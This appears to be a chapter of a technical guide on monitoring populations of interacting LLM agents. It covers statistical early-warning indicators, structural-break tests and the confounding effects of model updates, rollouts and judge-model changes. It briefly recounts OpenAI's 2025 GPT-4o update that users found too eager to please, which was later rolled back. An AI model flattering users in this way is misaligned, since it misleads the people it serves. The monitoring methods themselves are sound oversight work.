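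Chauvin and colleagues searched for Border Inputs at 131 endpoints from 34 providers and found at least one at 78% of them. The live monitoring used an earlier, separate list and detected eight changes. The best confirmation in either study is that one of these changes matches an entry in Together AI's changelog, which records that the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one on 29 January 2026. The eight changes correspond to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, compared with 0.9 in the log-probability study. These figures are rough because the endpoints and thresholds differed, but an analyst should expect a population's model to change detectably about once or twice a year.

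It is less certain whether the sensitivity carries over to the largest models. The controlled tests used models with at most 9 billion parameters, and the search for Border Inputs left out endpoints with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens. Some hosts also hide a model's reasoning, which contains the first word of its output.

Neither method can distinguish a new model from new server software, or an important update from a trivial one. For example, one step of extra training is detectable but will hardly change how strongly agents follow each other. Probes also have to use the same host, product and system prompt as the agents' requests. Probes sent straight to Anthropic's API in March 2026 would have missed everything happening in Claude Code. Six of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall scored have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way,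 so it is worth checking the contract first.

### Why the date should not come from the series itself

A population's average can seem to change even when nothing has changed, so when records are sparse, an analyst can't reliably identify a model update just by finding the hour at which the average seems to shift. Suppose the purchasing agents run for 3,000 hours with φ constant at 0.5, and the analyst divides the series into 15 windows of 200 hours and compares each window's autocorrelation with the next window's. Each of the 14 comparisons has a 5% chance of looking significant, so the chance that at least one does is about a half. An analyst who instead tries a cut at every hour is even more likely to find a false change.

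Economists had this argument decades ago over a closely related question, whether economic series have a unit root (φ = 1), which would mean they never recover from a disturbance. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, rejected a unit root for most of a set of US economic series once he allowed for one break at a date he took as known. Zivot and Andrews (1990), in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, objected to treating the crash of 1929 and the oil shock of 1973 as external to the economy, and argued that choosing break dates after seeing the data is a form of data-mining.

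In their version of the test, the date is unknown. They fit the equation with a break at every possible date and calculate a t-statistic each time: the estimate of φ, minus 1, divided by its standard error. They keep the lowest value, which is the one least favourable to a unit root. But the lowest of many values tends to be low even if φ = 1 and nothing ever broke. Lucchetti (2026), in *An improved density approximation for the Zivot–Andrews test*, simulated this on a large scale. For a break in level, half of all such series gave a value below −3.78. To keep false rejections to 5%, the critical value has to be −4.84. (Zivot and Andrews, with far fewer simulations, had put it at −4.80.)

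The stricter standard changed the results a good deal. *Unit Roots and Structural Breaks* (Byrne and Perman, 2006) reports that Perron had rejected a unit root for 10 of 13 series. Zivot and Andrews rejected it for three, or for six using critical values meant for very long series.

Placing the break wherever it fits best makes an agent population appear to recover faster than it does, so the analyst can too easily blame an update and miss a loss of stability. If the date of the update is known independently, the analyst can use that date with Perron's critical values for known dates, which are less strict than Zivot and Andrews's. Otherwise, the Zivot–Andrews approach is a reasonable fallback, but Byrne and Perman point out that its critical values assume that a series with a unit root has no break. A population that went through an update and also stopped recovering could therefore pass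 as stable.

An outside record helps little if the analyst consults it only after seeing a rise. The Claude Code case had six dated events, three starts and three ends, within 48 days. A day picked at random from those 48 has a 58% chance of falling within three days of one of these events, so a changelog entry close to the start of a rise proves little. It is safer to fix the list of dates and the probes' alarm thresholds before looking at the population's data, or to have a colleague who has not seen the data fix them. If several dates are still possible, the analyst has to count them all as attempts to find a match.

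### Updates made in response to behaviour

Zivot and Andrews's objection to the 1929 date also applies to model updates. An update reaches the agents from outside, but its timing may depend on what the agents have been doing.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) documents such a case. OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April 2025. Users found the model too eager to please. By 27 April OpenAI agreed, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On 28 April it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

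So within five days OpenAI made a planned update and two further changes in response to behaviour seen in use. All three would fit inside one 200-hour rolling window. Anthropic's reversals in 2026 also followed complaints from users. Both companies reacted to conversations with people, and I know of no documented case of a provider changing a model because a population of interacting agents was becoming unstable. But the mechanism would be the same, with the provider stepping in after the agents misbehave and their owners complain.

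This can mislead an analyst in two ways. If the population was already losing stability, the provider responds partway through the rise, and the analyst blames the response for the rise that prompted it. If the population was stable, the analyst credits the response with a recovery that would have happened anyway. Suppose φ stays at 0.5 and the provider checks the autocorrelation every 200 hours, rolling the model back whenever the reading is above 0.6. The readings that trigger a rollback average about 0.63. The next full window averages 0.5, so a rollback that has no effect appears to lower the autocorrelation by 0.13, or about two standard errors.

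The record should therefore include the reason for each update and the date on which the provider decided on it, if either is known. Dates announced before the rise began are the most useful, because an update scheduled in advance cannot be a response to the rise. Providers often announce retirement dates in advance. For example, Abraham and Bucknall reported in August 2026 that Amazon's hosting service, AWS Bedrock, would list Claude 3 Haiku until 10 September, 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own API. When such a deadline forces a population onto a new model, the change is close to a natural experiment.

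The order of events also helps, because an update cannot cause a rise that started before it. But some users may get the update before its official start date. OpenAI tried its new version on a small number of users before the launch and didn't give the date in its account.

Changes that the agents' owners make are the most likely to be reactive. The owners of a thousand purchasing agents will notice when offers start to swing and may well rewrite the prompts that same day, whereas a large provider may never notice the agents.

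### Uncertain dates and staged rollouts

Often the time of a model change can only be narrowed to a range. A changelog may give a day without an hour or time zone, and a daily probe can only place the change between two checks. The record should then include both the last time the old behaviour was confirmed and the first time the new behaviour was confirmed.

How precisely the analyst must date an update depends on the window. Suppose an update raises the purchasing agents' φ from 0.5 to 0.8 without changing their resting level. If the analyst dates it too early, the 200-hour "after" window will contain some data from before the update.

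| Dating error | Old data in the window | Expected autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.80 |
| One day | 12% | 0.78 |
| Three days | 36% | 0.73 |
| One week | 84% | 0.58 |

An error of a day hardly matters here, but an error of a week puts the reading within the ordinary scatter around 0.5, and the analyst could miss the change. The simplest remedy is to leave out the uncertain hours. If that removes too much data, the analyst can run the comparison with the earliest possible date and again with the latest, and check whether the conclusion changes.

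A staged rollout has no single date, so its record needs a start, an end, and the share of agents moved at several times in between. The purchasing agents' φ, like β, is an average over the agents, so it equals 0.5 + 0.3s when a share s has moved. When 60% have moved, φ is 0.68. An analyst who believed that everyone had switched would expect 0.8 and might conclude that the update was weaker than it was.

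Providers rarely publish that share, but the analyst can estimate it by sending probes through a random sample of the agents' own connections. If 40 of 100 respond like the new version, the estimated share is 40%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. This works only if each connection consistently reaches one version. Chishti and colleagues cite a 2025 incident in which routing errors affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If such errors affected a random 16% of requests, the chance of missing them would be 59% with three probes and less than 2% with 24.

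If only the start and end are known, the analyst has to assume a shape for the rollout. Byrne and Perman describe a formula for gradual breaks that can serve here:

s(t) = 1 − exp(−θ(t − T + 1)), from the starting hour T onwards

With a large θ, the switch is almost instant, while with a small θ the share of agents that have moved approaches 100% slowly. If 95% of the agents have moved by the 24th hour, θ is about 0.125. The formula then gives a share of 78% by the 12th hour and a population φ of 0.73. A rollout at a steady pace would have reached just under half of the agents by then, with a φ of 0.64. Over a single day, this difference is too small to matter for a 200-hour window. In a rollout that lasts for weeks, whole windows fall inside the transition, and the assumed shape can determine whether the update alone seems to explain the observed rise.

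## Checking whether a jump in the average explains the rise

Once the analyst has a date, the simplest explanation to test is a jump in the average level, with no change in recovery or noise. Suppose the new model opens every negotiation two units lower, which is two standard deviations of the purchasing agents' average offer. With φ = 0.5, the average moves half of that distance in the first hour and 94% of it within four hours, which is fast enough to count as a jump in a 200-hour window.

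### What the jump adds to each indicator

Let δ be the size of the jump, V the variance around the resting level, and p the share of the window's observations that come after the jump. The window's mean lies between the two levels, pδ from the old one and (1 − p)δ from the new one. Observations from before the jump are therefore off the mean by pδ on average, and later ones by (1 − p)δ in the other direction. Averaging the squares gives

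(1 − p)(pδ)² + p((1 − p)δ)² = p(1 − p)δ²

so the variance in the window is V + p(1 − p)δ².

The lag-1 autocorrelation is the average product of neighbouring deviations, divided by the variance. Neighbouring hours nearly always fall on the same side of the jump, so their average product rises by the same amount, from φV to φV + p(1 − p)δ². This gives

autocorrelation = (φV + p(1 − p)δ²) / (V + p(1 − p)δ²)

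Only the square of δ matters, so a jump upwards has the same effect as a jump downwards. For the purchasing agents, with V = 1, φ = 0.5 and δ = 2:

| Hours since the update | p | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

At hour 100, both indicators are well above their earlier levels, although a deviation still halves every hour, as before. Under the rule that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen use, an autocorrelation of about 0.72 is enough for an alarm, and the expected autocorrelation stays above that level for almost four days. A jump of 1 would have raised it only to 0.6.

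The joint rise does not by itself confirm that the agents have slowed, although the two readings are consistent with each other. If the agents had slowed to φ = 0.75 with the same hourly noise, the variance would be 1.71 with a standard error of about 0.32, so a measured variance of 2 would be unremarkable.

Some researchers also convert the autocorrelation and the variance into separate estimates of the recovery rate, and take agreement between the two as support for the method. At hour 100, the autocorrelation gives a rate of −ln 0.75, or 0.29 per hour. The estimate from the variance also needs the size of the noise. To get this, the analyst uses the same autocorrelation to predict each hour from the one before, then measures the errors. The errors have a variance of 0.875 and the series has a variance of 2, so the estimate is −½ ln(1 − 0.875/2), which is also 0.29. The true rate is 0.69.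 Liu, Morr and colleagues (2025) show in *The influence of data gaps and outliers on resilience indicators* that, in a series without gaps, one estimate follows algebraically from the other, apart from a term that depends almost entirely on the first observation. When they set the first value to zero in 10,000 simulated series, all the pairs of estimates fell on a single curve. This holds whatever process produced the data, so the agreement is hardly evidence of slowing.

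*Autocorrelation Test under Frequent Mean Shifts* points out that a changing mean can produce autocorrelation even when the noise is independent.

The 2025 paper adds that autocorrelation is hardest to estimate when the mean changes often. If the mean jumped by 2, agents that ignored one another (φ = 0) would show an autocorrelation of 0.5 at hour 100, the normal value for the purchasing agents.

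*Theory of Low Frequency Contamination from Nonstationarity and Misspecification* (Casini, Deng and Perron, 2021) proves a general version that covers any number of jumps. Each pair of stretches with different levels adds to the variance the product of their two shares of the window and the squared difference between their levels. Two downward jumps of 1 that divide the window into thirds add 0.67 to the variance, compared with 1 for a single jump of 2 in the middle.

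### Telling the hump from slower recovery

The hump in the table lasts exactly as long as the window, so the analyst can check for a level jump by recomputing the indicators with a window of 100 hours. If a jump caused the rise, the new hump will peak at hour 50 and end at hour 100. It will be just as high as before, because p(1 − p) still peaks at a quarter. If the population's φ instead drifts from 0.5 to 0.8 over 3,000 hours, the rise will last about 3,000 hours with either window. The shorter window makes the readings noisier, increasing the standard error of the autocorrelation from 0.06 to about 0.09.

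Halving the window does not rule out a feedback change, because that also produces a rise one window long. But the indicators stay high after a feedback change, whereas after a jump in the average they fall back once the jump has left the window. Casini and colleagues prove the underlying result, that a change in the mean biases a local estimate only if the change lies inside the window and well away from its edges.

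Waiting 200 hours for the autocorrelation to fall may take too long if the population really is losing stability. After 100 hours, the analyst can already compute the autocorrelation using only data from after the update. It should be about 0.5 if only the average jumped and about 0.75 if there is a real slowdown to φ = 0.75, a gap of nearly three standard errors.

If the provider rolls the update back after four days, the window contains a second jump, so the hump has a flat top and lasts 296 hours. The indicators may also settle at a new level if the agents' response is curved. In the majority-force equation, for example, a bias that moved the resting level also raised the recovery rate from 0.2 to 0.29.

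Correlations at longer lags give an answer without any waiting. In a population that recovers at a constant rate, the correlation between observations k hours apart is φᵏ, which soon becomes negligible. A level jump adds p(1 − p)δ² to the covariance at every lag, because two hours on the same side of the jump share the same displacement however far apart they are. These are the correlations at hour 100:

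| Lag (hours) | Level jump, φ = 0.5 | No jump, φ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The actual correlations for a jump are a little lower, because some pairs have one reading on each side of it. In a 200-hour window, the correlation is about 0.45 at lag 10 and 0.39 at lag 20. If φ is 0.75, the standard error at lag 10 is about 0.13, so a correlation of 0.45 would be almost three standard errors above the expected value.

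The correlation at lag k has to be compared with φᵏ, not with zero, because a population very close to a bifurcation also has high correlations at lag 10. With a jump of ten standard deviations, the lag-1 autocorrelation is about 0.97, and the lag-10 correlation no longer distinguishes the two explanations reliably, but a jump that large is easy to notice without it. A slow outside influence, such as a seasonal change in costs, can also keep long-lag correlations high, so the result shows that something moved the level, but not that the update did.

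The analyst should also check that the jump is large enough to explain the rise. Suppose that at hour 100 the variance is 2 and the lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.75, but the average has moved by only 1. The jump adds 0.25 to the variance. Subtracting 0.25 from both the variance and the lag-1 covariance leaves 1.75 and 1.25, and their ratio gives φ = 0.71, so most of the rise still needs another explanation.

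### Perron and the Great Crash

Economists faced this problem with much longer series when they debated whether a shock such as a recession lowers output permanently, as it would if output had a unit root (φ = 1). In 1982, Nelson and Plosser examined 14 US macroeconomic series and found a unit root in every one except the unemployment rate, according to Byrne and Perman.

Perron proposed that two events had created much of this apparent persistence. He treated the 1929 crash as a sudden change in the level of Nelson and Plosser's series, and the 1973 oil price shock as a change in the slope of the trend in postwar quarterly real GNP. His tests compared a unit root with stable fluctuations around a trend, and they allowed for the break under both hypotheses so that it would not bias the comparison.

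With the break included, Perron rejected a unit root for post-war GNP and for 11 of the 14 series, all except consumer prices, interest rates and the velocity of money. (Byrne and Perman's count of 10 out of 13 leaves out unemployment.) Perron concluded that most of the series fluctuate around a trend, and that only the shocks of 1929 and 1973 had lasting effects.

Perron also simulated series that were stable around a broken trend, and found that standard tests that ignored the break rarely rejected a unit root. These tests fit one line to the whole period. After a large enough break, observations stay on one side of that line for years. The regression has no term for a lasting shift in level, so it treats this as a deviation that does not fade.

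Perron proved that the problem persists however long the series is. Part of the reason is that, in the formula for a level jump, p(1 − p)δ² depends on the size and position of the jump, not on the number of observations. If the purchasing agents' window and the time since the update both doubled, the autocorrelation would still be 0.75. A change in slope is worse, because the distance from a single fitted line grows with the length of the series.

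Banerjee, Lumsdaine and Stock (1992) argue in *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit-Root and Trend-Break Hypotheses* that if the trend did shift, earlier studies that ignored the shift attributed too much persistence to ordinary shocks. They suggest interpreting the single break as a rough stand-in for a few large events that set the path of output for a decade or two. On this reading, output returns to that path within a business cycle after an ordinary shock.

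### When slow recovery looks like a jump

A population that recovers slowly can also look as if its average has jumped, because it can stay above its resting level for days and then below it for days.

Suppose the average over the 100 hours after an update is 2 lower than the average over the 100 hours before. If φ = 0.5, the standard error of that difference is about 0.24, so the gap is more than eight standard errors and chance is not a plausible explanation. If φ = 0.9, the variance is 3.95 and the standard error is about 1.13. The gap is then less than two standard errors, and the average could easily have shifted that much without the update. If an analyst used the variance of 3.95 but treated the hours as independent, they would calculate a standard error of 0.28 and report a jump of seven standard errors.

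*Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (2026), a paper on electricity demand, proves a strong version of this for noise with long memory, whose correlations fade so slowly that their sum is infinite. Many programs choose the number of breaks in a series by weighing the improvement in fit against a penalty for each extra break. If the program assumes that the noise has no memory, the improvement from a false break grows faster than the penalty as the series gets longer, so the chance of finding at least one false break approaches 100%. The purchasing agents' memory is shorter than that at any fixed φ below 1, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. But the arithmetic for φ = 0.9 shows the same risk in a series of only 200 hours.

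Since jumps inflate estimates of memory and memory produces false jumps, the paper estimates both together. It alternates between finding the best breaks for a given memory and the best memory for those breaks, until neither changes. If the date of the jump is known from outside the series, the analyst only has to estimate the jump's size and φ. The standard error of the jump must still allow for slow recovery. Otherwise, the populations closest to losing stability are the most likely to have their rise attributed to a harmless jump.

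### What a staged rollout does to the indicators

If the provider moves the agents over gradually, the average follows a ramp instead of jumping. With a share s of the agents on the new model, the resting level has moved by sδ. For a rollout at a steady pace over R hours and a window of n hours, the most that the ramp adds to the variance is

- δ²(1/4 − R/(6n)) if the rollout is shorter than the window
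- δ²n²/(12R²) if it is longer

The hump lasts for R + n hours, because the window has to pass over the whole ramp. For the purchasing agents, again with δ = 2 and n = 200:

| Length of rollout | Highest variance | Highest autocorrelation | Length of hump (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 2 | 0.75 | 200 |
| One day | 1.92 | 0.74 | 224 |
| One week | 1.44 | 0.65 | 368 |
| 400 hours | 1.08 | 0.54 | 600 |

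Spreading the rollout over one day makes little difference. Spreading it over a week makes the hump lower and almost twice as long, so it looks more like a gradual loss of stability. For the week-long rollout, halving the window to 100 hours shortens the hump only from 368 to 268 hours, but lowers the highest variance from 1.44 to 1.12. If the cause were a slow fall in the recovery rate, halving the window would leave the expected height almost unchanged.

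The observer can also record each agent's offer and measure the variance across agents, which requires no window. A partial rollout raises this variance too. In any one hour, a share s of the offers centres on the new level and the rest on the old one, so the derivation for the window applies with s in place of p. The pooled variance rises by s(1 − s)δ², which peaks at δ²/4 when half the agents have moved to the new level.

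If individual offers normally have a variance of 4 and an update shifts the average offer by 2, the variance across all agents rises to 5 when half of them have been updated. The increase lasts for as long as both versions are in use. If a provider stops at 50% for a month to compare the versions, the variance therefore plateaus, which an analyst could mistake for a lasting change in feedback. A histogram may not reveal the two versions, because two equal groups with bell-shaped distributions show separate peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, and these are one standard deviation apart. Grouping the agents by version shows that the variance within each group is still 4.

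### What remains after subtracting a trend

Subtracting a smoothed trend first, as Dakos and colleagues did, reduces the effect of a level jump but does not remove it.

A centred moving average replaces each hour's value with the mean of the hours around it. Just before a jump of size δ, almost half of those hours are already at the new level, so the moving average has moved by about δ/2 while the population has not moved. Subtracting the moving average therefore leaves a residue of about δ/2 in one direction just before the jump and in the other direction just after it. The residue shrinks to zero half a moving-average width from the jump on either side.

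For a jump of 2, the residue reaches 1, which is one standard deviation of the average offer. With a 100-hour moving average, the residue adds about 0.17 to the variance of a 200-hour window that contains all of it, compared with 1 if the analyst subtracts nothing. The residue also begins 50 hours before the update, so in a retrospective analysis the indicators can start to rise before the update that causes the rise. An analyst who relies on the order of events may then wrongly rule the update out. A trailing average avoids this problem because it uses only past hours, but it leaves most of δ in the data just after the jump.

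Fitting a straight line within each window has a similar drawback. Casini and colleagues warn that subtracting a trend of the wrong shape leaves apparent persistence in the data. Even after the best-fitting line is subtracted, a single jump of size δ can still add up to δ²/12 to the variance. For the purchasing agents, this is up to 0.33, enough to raise the autocorrelation to 0.63.

A narrower moving average leaves a shorter residue of the jump, but it also removes more of the slow swings that indicate a loss of stability. With a 25-hour window, the variance falls only from 1 to 0.87 at φ = 0.5, but from 3.95 to about 1.5 at φ = 0.9. The slower population then appears less than twice as variable as the normal one, when the real ratio is almost four. If the date of the jump is known, a regression with a step at that date can remove the jump without flattening those swings.

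## Checking whether noise or measurement explains the rise

A jump in the average may explain only part of a rise in the indicators. If they are still high after the analyst subtracts the jump, the update may have changed the random disturbances or how the observer measures the population. Either change can raise the indicators even when the agents recover from a push as fast as they did before.

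### Larger disturbances

If an update doubles the variance of the hourly noise, the variance of the purchasing agents' average offer rises from 1 to 2 as the rolling window fills with new data. The covariance between neighbouring hours doubles too, so the autocorrelation stays near 0.5.

This pattern is fairly easy to distinguish from slower recovery. If slower recovery doubled the variance while the hourly noise stayed the same, φ would rise to 0.79, which is nearly five standard errors above 0.5 in a 200-hour window.

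Some models behave more variably than others. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), four models repeatedly attempted the same 200 questions, for 8,000 runs in all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.3 different sequences of actions per question, and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 4.2.

In a large population, though, most of this individual randomness averages out. Suppose the purchasing agents' hourly noise variance is 0.75, with 0.05 coming from individual randomness and 0.70 from news that reaches every agent. A new model that doubles the individual part raises the variance of the average offer from 1 to 1.07, while one that reacts 41% more strongly to the news raises it to 1.93. A large rise is therefore more likely to come from a change in how agents respond to shared information than from a more erratic model.

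### Errors in the readings

The observer sees a reading of the average offer, which may contain an error. Suppose the errors have variance R and are independent from hour to hour. They add R to the variance but nothing to the covariance between neighbouring hours, so

variance = V + R

autocorrelation = φV/(V + R)

Suppose a population has a true variance V of 1 and a true autocorrelation φ of 0.8. If the variance of the measurement noise, R, falls from 1 to 0.25, the measured variance falls from 2 to 1.25 and the measured autocorrelation rises from 0.40 to 0.64. An analyst who converts these autocorrelations into recovery rates gets 0.92 per hour before the change and 0.45 after it, so the population seems to recover half as fast, even though its true rate is 0.22 per hour throughout.

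Better measurement can therefore look like a loss of stability if you watch only the autocorrelation. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) describes the same problem in satellite data, where newer, less noisy sensors can raise the autocorrelation. With agents, judging more transcripts may have the same effect, even without a better instrument. If the errors come from judging a small random sample of transcripts, judging four times as many each hour cuts R from 1 to 0.25.

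A few gross errors have a similar effect. Suppose the observer's software misreads the purchasing agents' average by 10 units in two of the window's 200 hours. This adds about 1 to the variance and halves the autocorrelation to 0.25. Repairing the software then doubles the autocorrelation. Liu and colleagues found the same bias in simulated series with 5% of the values missing and another 5% replaced by outliers. Larger outliers lowered the autocorrelation more, which made the simulated systems look more stable than they were.

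### When a model does the scoring

Many populations have no price to record. To track how hostile the agents' messages are, for example, an observer may have another model, called a judge, score the transcripts. The judge's provider can update it even if the agents' own model stays the same. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that scores can then change even though the responses are fixed.

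Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Five of the models were successors to others in the study, and all five graded differently from their predecessors, from 133 points harsher to 125 points more lenient. A shift like this appears as a level jump in a population's series, and the analyst can test for one. But a new judge can also change the random error and the scale.

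Each judge graded every essay at least three times at a temperature of 0.7. Repeated grades of the same essay had a variance of 1,877, or a standard deviation of 43 points. Temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of this variance, depending on the judge. Setting the temperature to zero to get steadier scores therefore lowers the measurement variance, R, and raises the measured autocorrelation.

However, repeated grading reveals only part of the error. The judges also disagreed about particular essays in ways that persisted across repeats, with a variance of 3,471. If an observer scores different transcripts every hour, errors of this kind also vary from hour to hour, and on Sunkavalli's figures, repeats would reveal only about a third of the total error variance.

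A change of scale can be even more misleading. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) scored the same research proposals with older and newer versions of three models. The newer Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each one. With this judge, a population's series could become almost flat. The newer Qwen and Gemma separated sound proposals from flawed ones much more clearly than the older versions, with the measure of separation rising from 1.88 to 3.17 for Qwen and from 1.00 to 3.92 for Gemma.

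A more discriminating judge may exaggerate a population's real movements. Suppose it doubles them while its random error stays at R = 1. With V = 1 and φ = 0.8, the measured variance rises from 2 to 5 and the autocorrelation from 0.40 to 0.64, even though the population has not changed.

The best way to detect a changed judge is to have it score material that has not changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. The current judge re-scores one of them at regular intervals, and a shift in these scores can only come from the judge. In Li's tests, this method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the monitored system. A conventional test repeated after every new observation raised false alarms in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

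The fixed set can be small if the shift is large. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of Sunkavalli's five version changes at least 86% of the time, but the smallest change, a shift of 19 points, needed about 100. These methods mainly detect a change in the average score, so for the warning indicators the analyst should also compare how much scores vary across the fixed transcripts and how much repeated scores of the same transcript differ.

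### Disturbances with a memory

If the purchasing agents go on reacting to supplier news for several hours, the noise has an hour-to-hour correlation ρ, and the autocorrelation of the average offer is (φ + ρ)/(1 + φρ). Boettner and Boers (2022), in *Critical slowing down in dynamical systems driven by nonstationary correlated noise*, derive the variance as well. If the noise keeps its overall variance s², the result is

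variance = s²/(1 − φ²) × (1 + φρ)/(1 − φρ)

With φ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.4, the autocorrelation is 0.75 and the variance is 1.5. The variance rises because successive disturbances tend to push in the same direction, so each one adds to what remains of the last. If the new part of each disturbance keeps its full size and the part carried over from earlier disturbances is added to it, the variance reaches 1.79.

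Slower recovery at φ = 0.75 would give the same autocorrelation and a variance of 1.71, which is too close to both 1.5 and 1.79 to tell apart reliably in a 200-hour window. Correlations at longer lags expose a level jump, but they don't help much here because the standard error is about 0.13, and at a lag of five hours the correlation is 0.08 with remembered news and 0.24 with slower recovery.

Even with more data, the series alone is not enough to tell whether the agents recover slowly from brief disturbances or quickly from long-lasting ones, because swapping the values of φ (recovery) and ρ (disturbances) leaves the correlation at every lag unchanged. Boettner and Boers offer an estimator that separates φ from ρ, but its user has to decide which is larger.

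They also tested how often the standard indicators, variance and autocorrelation, give false alarms. They simulated an equation with no tipping point and a constant recovery rate, and raised ρ steadily from 0 to 0.6. For each series, they made 1,000 scrambled copies with the same overall variance and autocorrelation but no real trend, and checked whether the indicators rose more steeply in the original than in the copies. Both indicators gave false alarms in nearly 100% of the series. Longer series made the problem worse because the effect of the rising ρ stood out more clearly.

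The indicators remain useful if the memory of the noise stays constant. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds that such noise changes the size of the warning, but both indicators still tend to rise near a threshold. With ρ fixed at 0.4, slowing from φ = 0.5 to φ = 0.8 raises the autocorrelation from 0.75 to 0.91 and the variance from 1.5 to 4.0. Without memory in the noise, the same slowing only about doubles the variance.

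An update that gives agents a longer memory can change more than the noise, depending on what they remember. Remembering supplier news prolongs the disturbances, but remembering one another's offers alters the feedback. For example, the purchasing agents might respond to the average gap over the last two hours instead of the last hour alone, with the same total weight of 0.5. In the long run, a push would then shrink to 64% of its size each hour instead of 50%.

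Experiments suggest that this second kind of memory affects how a population settles. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran 432 simulations in which 16 agents on Gemini 2.0 Flash tried to choose the same letter as their neighbours. The agents remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 encounters. Longer memory made decentralised networks settle more slowly and centralised ones settle faster, often with several competing letters still in use. The agents' choices were consistent with predicting what each partner would do from its past behaviour, so their memory was part of the feedback.

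In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026), agents running on the same model moved around a simulated space and could cooperate with their neighbours or exploit them. As their memory got longer, stable cooperative groups gave way to groups that repeatedly formed and collapsed, and then to scattered agents that no longer cooperated. An analyst who learns that an update lengthened the agents' memory therefore has reason to suspect that the feedback changed too.

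### When the indicators move in opposite directions

Slower recovery raises both variance and autocorrelation if nothing else changes, while a change in random measurement error moves them in opposite directions. So if one rises as the other falls, the analyst should suspect the measurement first. For the same reason, *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* recommends checking that the two show similar trends before treating them as a warning.

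The rule is useful but can fail in both directions:

| Change | Variance | Autocorrelation | Actual recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading error falls from R = 1 to 0.25 | 2 → 1.25 | 0.40 → 0.64 | Unchanged |
| Judge doubles the real movements, error stays at R = 1 | 2 → 5 | 0.40 → 0.64 | Unchanged |
| Noise gains a memory of ρ = 0.4 | 1 → 1.5 | 0.5 → 0.75 | Unchanged |
| φ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, noise variance falls from 0.75 to 0.3 | 1 → 0.83 | 0.5 → 0.8 | Slower |

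(The first two rows use the population with V = 1 and φ = 0.8, and the other two use the purchasing agents.)

The last row is the most likely to mislead. A new model that follows the other agents more closely but reacts less to news makes the population less stable, yet the variance falls. An analyst who applied the rule mechanically would wrongly attribute the fall to better measurement.

The product of the two indicators gives a rough check because it equals the covariance between neighbouring hours, which independent reading errors do not affect. The product stays at 0.8 when R falls from 1 to 0.25, but it rises from 0.50 to 0.67 in the last row. With 200-hour windows, that rise is smaller than its standard error. Reaching two standard errors would take about 1,250 hours on each side of the update, so checking the measurement directly is usually quicker.

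### Averaging over many populations

Averaging indicators across many populations does not always give a clearer answer. In *Reliability of resilience estimation based on multi-instrument time series*, Smith, Zotta and colleagues (2023) show how averaging can go wrong with satellite records of vegetation, which combine data from instruments of different quality.

They simulated a daily signal for the years 1987 to 2017, with a constant recovery rate and constant noise. They then added random errors to imitate five satellites that differed in reliability and years of operation, and averaged the readings from whichever satellites were running each day. They averaged the result over two-week periods and computed both indicators in five-year windows. They repeated this 1,000 times. Since the underlying system never changed, any trend common to the simulations had to come from the changing mix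 of satellites.

With large measurement errors, autocorrelation and variance moved in opposite directions even within individual series. With smaller errors, they generally moved together within a series, because chance fluctuations in the signal outweighed the effect of the satellites. But when Smith and colleagues took the median of the 1,000 curves for each indicator, the two medians still moved in opposite directions.

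Averaging over series, like averaging over agents, does not remove a change that affects all of them at once. Suppose a measurement change raises the autocorrelation by 0.02 in each of 1,000 independent series. That shift would be too small to notice in a single series with a standard error of 0.06. But the average over all 1,000 has a standard error of about 0.002, so the same shift is roughly ten standard errors.

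In the real vegetation record, the worldwide medians changed in much the same way as the simulated ones, but the two indicators moved together at most individual locations. Smith and colleagues therefore consider the local results reliable and advise caution with the worldwide averages.

A provider-wide update creates the same problem for someone who monitors many separate markets of purchasing agents, for example 50. If the new model writes its offers in a tidier format, reading errors fall in all 50 markets on the same day. The average autocorrelation then rises clearly, which could be mistaken for a general loss of stability. The agreement between the markets adds little evidence of instability, because they all had the same update.

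Averaging the raw series before computing the indicators can reduce the false rise in autocorrelation. If ten markets move together but have independent reading errors, averaging them cuts R to a tenth and leaves the common movement intact. The false rise from 0.40 to 0.64 then shrinks to a rise from 0.73 to 0.78. If the markets move independently, averaging shrinks their real movements along with the errors, and the false rise is as large as in a single market.

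Averaging in this order does not remove a level jump that the markets share. If the average offer jumps by 2 in each of 50 markets, the average across the markets also jumps by 2, but the markets' independent fluctuations partly cancel, which cuts the ordinary variance from 1 to 0.02. With φ = 0.5 and the jump halfway through the window, the autocorrelation of the averaged series reaches 0.99, compared with 0.75 in a single market. The analyst has to remove the jump from each series before averaging.

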